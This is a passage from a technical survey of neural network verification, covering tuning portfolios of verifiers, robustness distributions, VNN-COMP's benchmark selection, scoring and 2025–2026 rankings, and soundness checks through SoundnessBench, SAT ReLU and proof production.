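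Hydra ran for four rounds, each with two 24-hour runs of SMAC, for a total of 192 hours plus validation. For each digit classifier, König used 92 instances for training and another 92 for validation, and discarded any configuration that did not improve the portfolio on the validation set. The final portfolios had two or four configurations.

König measured total CPU time, so a portfolio could not look faster just by using more cores. The default solver and the portfolio had the same CPU time budget for each instance. For MIPVerify this was 38,400 CPU seconds, enough to run one core for 38,400 seconds or four cores for 9,600 seconds each.

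The table compares the portfolios with the default settings. SDPdMLPA is a digit classifier trained for robustness, mnistnet is another digit classifier, and ACAS Xu is the set of aircraft networks. The PAR10 scores are in CPU seconds and leave out instances that no method solved.

| Verifier and network | Timeouts, default | Timeouts, portfolio | PAR10, default | PAR10, portfolio | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
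| MIPVerify, SDPdMLPA | 17.66% | 14.96% | 20,117 | 8,478 | 2.4 |
| MIPVerify, mnistnet | 1.57% | 1.38% | 2,969 | 1,844 | 1.6 |
| Venus, SDPdMLPA | 9.76% | 6.10% | 6,534 | 636 | 10.3 |
| Venus, mnistnet | 1.63% | 0.58% | 1,975 | 272 | 7.3 |
| Venus, ACAS Xu | 1.75% | 1.17% | 1,314 | 443 | 3.0 |

König reports a speed-up of 4.7 for MIPVerify on SDPdMLPA, but that figure compares the portfolio with Gurobi running on all 32 cores. The default solver used CPU time more efficiently on one core, and the table's ratio of 2.4 compares the portfolio with that stronger baseline.

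The ratios for Venus also depend heavily on the penalty for timeouts. On SDPdMLPA, default Venus timed out on 379 instances that the portfolio solved, and each counts as 144,000 seconds. If each timeout counted only as the 14,400 seconds it used, the averages would be about 1,310 seconds for default Venus and 430 for the portfolio, and the speed-up would be about 3 instead of 10.3. The portfolio would still be much faster, and it solved over 360 more of the 10,000 instances.

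Tuning may not account for all of the gain. Venus normally adds its own cutting planes and switches off some of Gurobi's. For the portfolio, König switched off Venus's cuts so that SMAC could tune Gurobi's. The results don't include Venus with this change and otherwise default Gurobi settings, so they don't show how much of the gain came from switching off Venus's cuts alone.

### A bug and a null result for nnenum

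Cotino (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of complementary NNENUM portfolios for neural network verification*, tried to find out why Auto-Verify did not achieve similar gains. In one test, α,β-CROWN performed almost identically with tuned and default settings. The cause was a bug in Auto-Verify, which started the verifiers in a portfolio without passing on their configurations, so they all ran with default settings. Adding one line of code fixed the bug.

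Cotino doesn't say whether the bug affected Spek's tuned portfolios, and Spek's CIFAR results give mixed evidence. The CIFAR portfolio had two configurations of α,β-CROWN, which finished first on 49% and 47% of the solved instances. Two identical copies would produce a similar split. But if both had run with default settings, the portfolio should have solved about as many instances as α,β-CROWN alone, and it solved 326 fewer. Either the tuned settings took effect and caused failures, or the copies interfered with each other, for example by competing for memory.

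After fixing the bug, Cotino built portfolios of one, two or three nnenum configurations for digit classifiers from the competition. nnenum runs on CPUs and rarely crashes on these networks, which removed two of the difficulties that Spek had faced. Hydra had 24 hours for each portfolio and between 8 and 512 training instances. These are some of the results, with times in seconds:

| Configurations | Training instances | Mean time | PAR10 |
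|---|---|---|---|
| Default nnenum | – | 47 | 339 |
| 1 | 64 | 84 | 538 |
| 1 | 128 | 51 | 356 |
| 1 | 512 | 88 | 523 |
| 2 | 64 | 84 | 538 |
| 2 | 256 | 65 | 346 |
| 2 | 512 | 66 | 357 |
| 3 | 16 | 78 | 496 |
| 3 | 64 | 81 | 527 |

Every tuned portfolio had a worse mean time and PAR10 score than default nnenum, although the closest was only 2% behind on PAR10. Using more training instances did not consistently help, and training on one network structure instead of three did not help either.

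Some of the individual figures may be unreliable, because the results for one configuration and for two are identical with 16, 32 or 64 training instances, which would be very unlikely in separate experiments. However, Cotino's plots of running times for each instance also show the tuned portfolios performing worse than the default.

### Why tuning helped Gurobi but not the newer verifiers

The simplest explanation is that König had more time and an easier search. König gave Hydra eight times as long, and only 92 training instances per digit classifier. Gurobi's manual also documents its parameters, while Spek had to work out many of the verifiers' permitted values.

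The default settings may matter as well. Gurobi's defaults have to suit every kind of optimisation problem, so tuning can specialise them for neural networks. nnenum was designed for verification, and Spek notes that it was the only one of the four tools to use a single configuration for the whole 2022 competition. Its defaults may already be close to the best that tuning can find for digit classifiers.

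Running several configurations at once also affects Gurobi and nnenum differently. König gave each copy of Gurobi one core, and the default solver had performed no better with 4 or 32 cores than with one for the same CPU time. nnenum spreads its case splits over many cores, so two copies on one machine each get half as many cores.

None of this fully explains Cotino's results for portfolios with a single configuration. That configuration could use all of the machine's resources and still did worse than the default, even on the instances used to tune it. A working search could have avoided this by testing the default on those instances and keeping it if nothing else did better. Cotino suspects another fault in Auto-Verify and suggests checking its version of Hydra first. The null result is therefore good evidence against using Auto-Verify to tune nnenum, but only weak evidence that nnenum's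 configurations can't complement each other.

For now, a portfolio of different verifiers with default settings is the safer choice. Anyone who tunes a verifier should compare the tuned settings with the defaults on instances that weren't used for tuning.

### Robustness distributions

All these experiments fix ε in advance. The same Leiden group, with colleagues elsewhere, developed VERONA, a package that searches for the largest ε that a verifier can prove for each input. Bosman, Berger and colleagues call this value the critical ε in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. A robustness distribution shows how the critical ε varies over many inputs to the same network.

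The distribution gives information that a test at one fixed ε can't. Suppose two networks are both robust on 80% of the test images at ε = 0.01. On the first, most of those images might fail at 0.011, while on the second they might remain safe up to 0.05. With the distribution, the user also doesn't have to decide in advance which ε matters.

For the two-neuron network from the first section, class B scores at most 2ε in a box of radius ε around (0, 0). With c = 1.5, the network's answer stays the same until 2ε exceeds 1.5, so the critical ε is 0.75.

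A verifier can find this value by binary search, because a proof for one box covers every smaller box, and a counterexample in one box also lies in every larger box. Bosman and colleagues use a variant called k-binary search, which runs k queries in parallel. With k = 3 and candidate values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.5, a search could go like this:

1. Test 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 at the same time.
2. The query for 0.8 finds a counterexample. Stop the query for 1.2, because the same counterexample applies there.
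3. The query for 0.4 returns "holds". The answer now lies between 0.4 and 0.8.
4. Test 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. All three hold, so the result is 0.7.

Ordinary binary search would need about four rounds of one query each. The true value is 0.75, so the result is a lower bound, and a finer grid would bring it closer. If the query for 0.7 had timed out, the search could have guaranteed only 0.6. Timeouts therefore make a network look less robust than it is, especially if it is hard to verify.

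Bosman and colleagues computed these distributions for 12 widely used digit classifiers, using only images that the networks classified correctly. For 11 of the 12, the values were consistent with a log-normal distribution in a statistical test. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, and here the long tail consists of inputs that tolerate unusually large changes. If the pattern is reliable, a user could verify a sample of inputs and estimate how many others would fail at a given ε. The estimate wouldn't prove robustness for any input outside the sample.

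Training and test images showed no significant difference on these networks. An image with a high critical ε on one network usually had a high one on the others too, but there were exceptions, and the correlation was weaker for test images. Testing one network is therefore not a safe substitute for testing another.

Most of the networks trained on adversarial examples did not follow the log-normal pattern, although this training usually made them more robust. The training also tended to increase the computation needed for verification. For some networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on traffic signs, complete verification took so long that the distributions were imprecise.

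### Using VERONA, and the state of both packages

VERONA, presented by Bosman, Berger and colleagues in *VERification Of Neural Architectures (VERONA)*, runs the whole experiment from one script. The user supplies a folder of images with their correct labels, a folder of networks and a list of ε values. It also provides scripts that spread the work over several machines and run CPU and GPU verifiers on suitable ones.

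According to ADA Research Group's *How to guides*, VERONA can use attacks instead of a verifier. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the critical ε. Because attacks can miss counterexamples, a distribution based only on them can make a network look more robust than it is. Adding a verifier gives a lower bound, and the critical ε must lie between the two.

If Auto-Verify is installed in the same environment, VERONA detects it and makes its four verifiers available. With Auto-Verify as the back-end, users can run the search without VERONA having to tune any settings. They can also add other verifiers by writing a short Python class.

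The installation instructions for VERONA, now at version 1.0.3, specify Auto-Verify 0.1.4 or later. Cotino found the configuration bug in Auto-Verify 0.1.3. DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, listed Auto-Verify 1.0.0 in January 2026. Before relying on a tuned portfolio in any version, users should quickly test two very different configurations to check that the settings take effect.

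Auto-Verify's documentation lists the original four verifiers and doesn't mention one designed for L2 (straight-line) distance. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for that distance and reports that it makes α-CROWN's bounds much tighter on networks with up to 65,000 neurons. Users who need L2 robustness can check whether their version of Auto-Verify supports it and, if not, run a suitable verifier separately.

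## VNN-COMP: how verifiers are scored on benchmark networks

In the studies described so far, researchers mostly ran verifiers that other groups had written, often with default settings. In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, each team prepares its own tool and the organisers run all the tools on the same benchmarks. The results show how well a verifier performs when its developers have set it up for the task, which is often better than a new user will achieve.

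### From proposal to final run

A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one digit classifier checked on 100 images. The VNN-COMP organisers ask anyone who proposes a benchmark to provide the networks in ONNX, the properties in VNN-LIB, and a way to generate instances from a random seed. With a new seed, the organisers can produce instances that the teams have not seen.

Each tool team then votes on which benchmarks to score. A benchmark with votes from at least half the teams enters the regular track, which determines the ranking. Any other benchmark with at least one vote enters the extended track, which has separate results. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports the first use of this split. The vote tends to keep benchmarks that few tools can read out of the ranking. In 2025, for example, the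 traffic-sign benchmark was in the extended track, and only α,β-CROWN had results on it.

Teams have a few weeks to prepare for the chosen benchmarks. In 2025, VNN-COMP finalised the list on 21 June and closed tool submissions on 14 July. The 2026 timetable in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) allowed about a month, from the vote on 29 May to the tool deadline on 30 June.

A benchmark's proposer sets a time limit for each instance, and these limits should total at most six hours, such as six instances of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes. The organisers measure how long each tool takes to start and extend that tool's time limits to compensate. In 2025, this overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV, a large difference when an instance's limit is 20 seconds.

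Teams choose between Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU, another has 32 and a recent GPU, and a third has 8 and an older GPU. All tools get the same time limits, whereas König and colleagues cut the limit for GPU tools by a factor of 46.9 to equalise costs. Three of the seven tools ran on the CPU machine in 2025, and ten of the thirteen used the newer GPU in 2026.

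The final run is automatic. Each team supplies scripts that install its tool, prepare an instance and run the tool on it. In 2026, the organisers published their evaluation platform, so a team can do a trial run of the whole process on its own server.

### Three contrasting benchmarks

The table compares three benchmarks from the 2025 competition. Its last row gives the number of instances that α,β-CROWN solved.

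| | ACAS Xu | VGGNet16 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 45 | 1 | 2 |
| Parameters per network | 13,000 | 138 million | 2.5–3.8 million |
| Inputs | 5 | 150,528 | 3,072 |
| Instances | 186 | 18 | 200 |
| Time limit | 116 s | about 20 min | 100 s |
| Solved by α,β-CROWN | 186 | 18 | 129 |

ACAS Xu consists of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks from the earlier sections. Four of its properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which gives 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. Early verifiers took from seconds to days on each instance and did not finish some. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 within the time limit, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between the best tools. Its networks and properties are also fixed, so a team can tune its tool on the exact instances used in the final run.

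VGGNet16 classifies ImageNet photographs and has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an aircraft network. Its properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to every input value. nnenum solved 15 of the 18 instances without a GPU. A change to one pixel probably leaves most neurons stable, so a verifier has few cases to split despite the network's size.

The CIFAR-100 benchmark is much harder, although its networks are far smaller. It tests the local robustness of two residual networks, with 17 and 19 convolutional layers, that classify small colour photographs into 100 categories. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it, with 100 test images for each network. The team first removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. The team also kept some instances with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to help expose unsound verifiers.

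### What filtering does to the results

Removing easy instances can widen the relative gap between two tools. Suppose CROWN can prove 60 out of 100 images robust, an attack can refute another 20, and the last 20 need branch and bound. Tool A solves 90 images, and tool B, which has no branch and bound, solves 80. If the proposer removes the 60 images that CROWN can prove, A solves 30 of the remaining 40 and B solves 20, so B's total falls from 89% of A's to 67%.

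Filtering makes sense in a competition because instances that every tool solves don't affect the ranking. But it makes α,β-CROWN's 129 out of 200 a poor estimate of how many ordinary CIFAR-100 images it could settle. The results also understate the value of fast methods, since the instances they would have settled are missing. A quick first stage may save a platform more time on an unfiltered set of images than the competition suggests.

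The choice of filter matters too. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN, and Li and colleagues found that such training can suit a network to a verifier that uses the same method. This may help explain why CORA, a zonotope-based tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved none of these instances in 2025.

The α,β-CROWN team filtered another benchmark, ViT, even more heavily. It contains small vision transformers, image classifiers that use the same attention mechanism as language models. The team removed images that plain CROWN could easily verify and those for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. Few refutable instances remain, so, as the team acknowledges, a wrong "holds" is unlikely to be detected. Brix and colleagues describe such an error in the 2024 version of Marabou, which was unsound on the ViT networks because the solver Gurobi could wrongly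 rule out counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team exposed the problem, which the scoring had not revealed.

### The scoring rule

A verifier earns 10 points for a correct verdict, whether "holds" or "violated", and loses 150 for a wrong one. It earns nothing for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown". The competition has not given a bonus for speed since 2024. The organisers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool scores 100, and add up each tool's scores across the benchmarks.

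For example, suppose tool A solves 80 instances correctly, while tool B solves 60 correctly and gets one wrong. A has 800 points and B has

60 × 10 − 150 = 450.

A's score is 100 and B's is 450/800 × 100 = 56.25. Without the error, B would have scored 75.

Scaling gives every benchmark the same weight, however many instances it has. In 2025, the regular track included cersyve, with 12 instances on controller safety, and safeNLP, with 1,080 on sentence classification. One cersyve instance therefore counted as much as 90 from safeNLP.

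The penalty is large, but it doesn't always discourage guessing. If a tool returns "holds" without a proof and has a probability p of losing points for it, the expected gain is

10·(1 − p) − 150·p,

which is positive when p is below 1/16, or about 6%. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer, so they treat a "holds" as wrong only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. On an instance that is hard to refute, a wrong guess will often earn 10 points.

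The total loss is also limited, because the published scores count a negative benchmark total as zero. A tool with hundreds of wrong verdicts on one benchmark gets the same score there as a tool that did not enter, even though a wrong "holds" can be much worse than no answer for someone relying on a proof.

### The 2025 results under two rules

Kaulen and colleagues published two rankings for 2025 because of a dispute over counterexamples. The organisers check each counterexample by running the network on it, but some counterexamples broke the property on one machine and not on another because the machines rounded differently. The official ranking accepted only counterexamples that broke the property in the organisers' own environment. The alternative ranking allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

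The regular track had 16 benchmarks with 2,699 instances, so the highest possible score was 1,600. The last three columns show the results with the tolerance.

| Tool | Score | Solved | Errors | Score | Solved | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 1,600.0 | 2,575 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 1,360.1 | 2,425 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 1,218.5 | 2,090 | 2 |
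| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 954.6 | 1,854 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 697.3 | 1,082 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 740.8 | 1,596 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 529.0 | 1,057 | 437 |

α,β-CROWN won under both rules and solved 95% of the instances. The tolerance moved NNV from fifth place to sixth, behind nnenum.

Each tool has the same number of correct "violated" verdicts in both rankings. The tolerance affected only "holds" verdicts, and 433 of these changed from correct to wrong because another tool's counterexample now counted against them.

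NNV lost its place because of CIFAR-100 alone. It returned "holds" on 190 of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. Together that makes 219 verdicts, so the two tools must have contradicted each other at least 19 times. The official ranking nevertheless gave both of them full credit. NNV had the most points on the benchmark, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score there to 67.9. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's verdicts became errors, and its total fell to

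171 × 10 − 19 × 150 = −1,140,

which counts as zero. α,β-CROWN's score rose to 100.

The 190 verdicts probably came from NNV's conformal method. NNV proved nothing on a similar benchmark of TinyImageNet photographs, and its team describes the conformal method as the tool's option for larger networks. The method gives only a statistical guarantee, so if it did produce the verdicts, the competition scored statistical results as proofs.

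SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, runs the network on sample inputs and searches nearby for more extreme outputs. If none of the outputs it finds breaks the property, it returns "holds" without proving it. On the two-neuron network with c = 1.95, for example, it would wrongly return "holds" if the highest score it found for class B was 1.9, because B can score 2. Its developer calls its "holds" verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

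All 382 of SobolBox's additional errors were on safeNLP. It returned "holds" on 816 safeNLP instances, and with the tolerance, 403 of those verdicts (about half) were wrong. The official ranking counted only 21 of them as errors and gave SobolBox a score of 64.4 on the benchmark.

The tolerance gives the more credible result in nearly all the disputed cases. SobolBox and probably NNV had no proof for their 401 disputed verdicts. Another 30, from NeuralSAT and CORA, were on SoundnessBench, where every property was false that year. PyRAT's two are less certain because PyRAT accounts for rounding in its bounds, so it may have been right about the exact property.

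A tolerance can make a true property appear false. In the two-neuron network with c = 2.0000005, B's score is at most 2 in the box, so the property holds. But if x1 may exceed its limit of 1 by up to 0.000001, the input (1.0000005, 0) is allowed. That input gives B a score of 2.000001, which is above c, so the property appears to fail.

### The stricter rule in 2026

Ladner and colleagues describe a new rule that avoids this problem. The input must lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. There are three possible results:

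- **The output breaks the property exactly.** The tool earns full points, and any tool that returned "holds" has made an error.
- **The output misses by at most 10⁻⁴.** The tool still earns full points, but its counterexample doesn't count against other tools.
- **The output misses by more, or the input lies outside the region.** The counterexample is invalid.

With c = 2.00005, for instance, the input (1, 0) gives B a score of 2, which is 0.00005 too low to win. A tool would earn 10 points whether it returned "holds" or returned "violated" with this input. This is a reasonable compromise for a competition, but a platform has to give its user one answer. It could report such cases as "too close to call".

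### The 2026 results

The organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July 2026. The regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks, partly because VGGNet16, ViT and several others moved up from the extended track. The table shows the official rankings of selected tools over three years.

| Tool | 2024 (8 tools) | 2025 (7 tools) | 2026 (13 tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2 |
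| PyRAT | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CORA | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 9 |
| nnenum | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| SobolBox | – | 7 | 12 |
| Agate | – | – | 13 |
| Marabou | 3 | – | – |

The other three entrants in 2026 were Bright (seventh), n2v (eighth) and ACT (tenth). n2v is a Python successor to NNV from the same university.

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Its developers at Stony Brook University, who also work on nnenum, built it in about two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, MILP and branch and bound on a GPU. The work of reimplementing many published methods in one program used to be a major drawback of platforms like PRODeep, but Vibecheck suggests that experts can now do it much faster. Its high ranking doesn't prove that the code is sound, because the competition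 detects only errors that another tool exposes.

SuperSimple is a basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered as a baseline. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. Even without branch and bound or a GPU, it finished ahead of four other tools, perhaps partly because it entered every benchmark, while nnenum entered only 12. Kaulen also intends it to identify benchmarks that have become too easy, because one that SuperSimple nearly solves is of little use for comparing advanced verifiers.

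Agate is an early version of a new framework by David Shriver, the lead developer of DNNV. It combines the network and the property into a single model, instead of splitting the property into separate problems as DNNV does. Agate finished last partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid, so its result is little evidence about the design.

The 2026 competition also showed that tool developers are adopting VNN-LIB 2.0. Every benchmark in the regular track came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0, and four in the extended track came only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could read most of the new files and used version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not support. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

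### Using the ranking to choose back-ends

α,β-CROWN is the obvious first choice for a platform that can use a GPU. It has won three years in a row, and no other tool exposed an error in its 2025 results under either rule. Its margin over the next tool is less certain, partly because its developers proposed several of the benchmarks. In 2025, they had proposed or helped to propose four of the 16 in the regular track: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, NN4Sys and SoundnessBench. Without these four, the official scores would have been 1,199 for α,β-CROWN and 1,178 for NeuralSAT, and the gap would have shrunk from 137 points to 21.

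The large lead therefore came mainly from a few kinds of problem. This does not show that the choice of benchmarks was unfair, because the four were among the harder ones, where a better verifier can gain a larger lead, and other teams propose benchmarks too. On seven of the 16 benchmarks, at least three tools solved every instance. A designer whose networks resemble those in the seven could choose a back-end by speed, licence or hardware instead.

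Tuning makes it harder to predict how a tool will perform on a new network. NNV's team chooses a different sequence of methods for each benchmark, and PyRAT's team can select different domains. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition entry separately and asks people to use the main version except to reproduce the competition results. A platform that installs the main version with default settings may therefore perform worse than expected from the ranking, as β-CROWN's errors in the 79-network comparison illustrate.

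NeuralSAT's results may be a better guide to how verifiers perform without tuning. Its developers say it needs no tuning and runs on a wide range of the competition's benchmarks, and it still came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. Kaulen and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include reducing tuning and using benchmarks that track progress from year to year.

The ranking also doesn't show which tools complement each other, so a platform designer needs the results for individual benchmarks and instances. On MetaRoom, a 2025 benchmark of 100 instances about recognising indoor objects as a camera moves, α,β-CROWN solved 99 instances and PyRAT proved the remaining one. But PyRAT also returned "holds" on two instances for which α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples, the same two that became errors when the tolerance was applied. A platform that ran both tools and took the first verdict would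 gain one proof but risk two wrong answers.

A designer can look for such conflicts in the published results before choosing a combination. The competition's scripts also give the tools a common interface for installation and use, which reduces the work of writing wrappers. The designer should then run the chosen tools with default settings on networks outside the competition and check every counterexample on the original network.

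## SoundnessBench and proof checking: catching wrong verdicts

A platform can check a "violated" verdict by running the network on the counterexample, as DNNV does, but it can't check a "holds" verdict this way. Unless the verifier also supplies a proof, users have to trust the verifier's code.

Catching wrong verdicts matters most in a portfolio that accepts the first conclusive verdict. Suppose each of four verifiers wrongly returns "holds" on 1% of false properties. The share of false properties at risk of a wrong verdict is then between 1%, if all four fail on the same properties, and 4%, if no two fail on the same one. A property at risk may still get the right verdict, because another verifier may return a valid counterexample first. Adding a fifth verifier can increase the share at risk but not reduce it.

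Comparing different verifiers' verdicts reveals a wrong "holds" only if another verifier finds a counterexample, which is why the competition's scoring did not detect Marabou's errors on the ViT benchmark.

Ladner and colleagues report a similar pattern in the 2026 results. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, returned "holds" on all 200 ViT instances, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. On CIFAR-100, however, ACT proved only 35 instances against α,β-CROWN's 127, so its large lead on ViT needs independent confirmation, though its verdicts may all be correct.

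### Training networks with hidden counterexamples

To test verifiers without relying on a second one, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with counterexamples that they knew in advance. (This is a different Zhou from the first author of *Clip-and-Verify*.) The method has four steps:

1. Choose a random input, made up of 10, 25 or 75 numbers, and give it a random class. The distance ε is 0.2 or 0.5.
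2. Choose a counterexample near a corner of the box by moving every number up or down by at least 98% of ε. A box with 25 inputs has about 33 million corners.
3. Train the network to misclassify this point but resist attacks elsewhere in the box.
4. Run much stronger attacks and discard the instance if any of them succeeds.

The two aims in the third step conflict, so the training needs two special measures. One limits how badly the network misclassifies the planted point. If s is the correct class's score and w is the wrong class's, the penalty is

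max(0, s − w + 0.01).

It falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. A larger lead would make the point easier for a gradient attack to find.

Zhou and colleagues' other measure was to train on the attacks from the last 300 rounds, because a network that learns to resist the latest attack can become vulnerable to earlier ones again. In tests on four types of small convolutional network, training on only the latest attack produced no hidden counterexamples. Training on 300 rounds of attacks kept an average of 5.8 to 10 of the 10 planted points hidden.

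The finished benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. It also has 260 instances without planted counterexamples, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

### Which verifiers it caught

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, two of them with different splitting methods and one in two versions. The limit was 100 seconds per instance. Every "holds" in this table is wrong:

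| Verifier | Wrong "holds" | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 of 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 of 206 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | tanh and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | – |
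| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | – |

The last two tools could not read the vision transformers, which account for 20 instances.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the mean of each window. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. Take the values 0, 4, 4, 0 and a window of two. Steps of two give the means 2 and 2, but steps of one give 2, 4 and 2, so bounds based on the wrong step can miss the 4. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to the solver Gurobi.

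Passing the benchmark is much weaker evidence about a verifier's soundness than failing it. Zhou and colleagues also put deliberate bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested the altered verifiers on four of the networks. One bug randomly discarded some of the new subproblems in each round of branch and bound. The benchmark exposed this bug only when it discarded at least 38% to 45% of them, depending on the network.

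A slow or imprecise verifier also has fewer chances to give a wrong verdict, and one that always returned "unknown" would pass. PyRAT made no errors, but it found none of the hidden counterexamples and proved at most 45% of the ordinary instances for any type of network.

In 2026, the competition used a version of SoundnessBench with 60 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 59 and made an error on the other. The error reduced its score from 590 to 440, behind Vibecheck's 530. NeuralSAT solved 27 and made eight errors. The published counts combine wrong "holds" verdicts with invalid counterexamples, so they don't show which kind these errors were.

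### SAT ReLU: formulas with known answers

The SAT ReLU benchmark, proposed by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, encodes 100 logical formulas as ReLU networks, each with a single hidden layer. 50 of the formulas have a solution and 50 do not, which determines the correct answer for each network.

Take two variables, a and b, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The formula requires "a or b" and also "not a or not b". A network can compute

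y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1).

Each ReLU outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true, so y1 reaches 1 only when both clauses are true, for example at (1, 0).

The network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, however, and (0.5, 0.5) also gives y1 = 1. A second output rules this out by adding up

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

for each variable x. This expression equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x above it, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduced this condition and used it in 96 benchmarks. The verifier then looks for an input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. At (1, 0), y2 is 0 and the input is a valid counterexample, while at (0.5, 0.5) y2 is 1.

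If the formula also requires "not a or b" and "a or not b", it has no solution, so the correct verdict is "holds". The point (0.5, 0.5) still gives y1 = 1, so a verifier that mishandled the second output could wrongly return "violated". SAT ReLU can therefore expose both wrong "holds" and wrong "violated" verdicts without a second verifier.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 instances. CORA made one error and SuperSimple made 14, although SuperSimple's bounding methods are sound in theory. The benchmark covers only fully connected ReLU networks, so it would not have exposed the average-pooling bug.

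In 2025, the competition's official ranking gave points for the 30 wrong "holds" verdicts on SoundnessBench, because scoring depended on the other tools' counterexamples rather than on the benchmark's known answers. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers to score such benchmarks.

### Where errors come from

The average-pooling bug was a programming mistake, but rounding can cause errors even in a program that follows its algorithm correctly. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 1. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Different machines and libraries can add a network's terms in different orders, so the same input may get slightly different scores. Such differences caused the dispute over counterexamples that Kaulen and colleagues report.

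Rounding can also make a verifier's bounds too tight, and it affects the network itself. Albarghouthi cites work showing that networks proved robust in real-number arithmetic may not be robust at the level of individual bits. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness on CPUs, but that guarantee may not extend to GPUs.

Comparing verifiers' results doesn't reveal translation errors, such as a wrongly rescaled ε or a misread layer, if every verifier receives the same wrong problem. A platform can catch some of these errors by running the original and translated networks on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. It also needs to check the translated input bounds, because comparing the networks would not reveal a wrong ε.

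### What a proof contains

A proof lets a relatively simple program, called a proof checker, confirm a "holds" verdict without repeating the search. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proof production to Marabou, which combines linear programming with case splits.

The proof is a tree with the same splits as the verifier's search. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) explains that each leaf contains a list of multipliers based on Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction.

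For the two-neuron network with c = 2.5, a counterexample would need h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5. The proof needs three leaves:

| Case | What the constraints imply | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| h1 off | h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 ≤ 2 | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | h1 + h2 = x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
| both on | h1 + h2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2 | 2.5 ≤ 2 |

In the last case, the proof adds h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, then uses x1 ≤ 1 with a multiplier of 2. Marabou must find the multipliers, but the checker only needs to multiply and add. The checker also confirms that each split covers both states of the neuron.

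The tree can also contain lemmas, which are tighter bounds that Marabou derived during the search. For example, if z ≤ 2, then ReLU(z) ≤ 2. Multipliers can prove the bound on z, but the checker needs a separate rule to derive the bound on ReLU(z).

A complete check would catch the bug that discards subproblems even if it discarded only one, because the tree would lack a branch. It would also catch a bound that doesn't follow from the constraints. SoundnessBench missed small versions of such bugs because it detects a bug only if the bug changes a verdict on one of the benchmark's instances.

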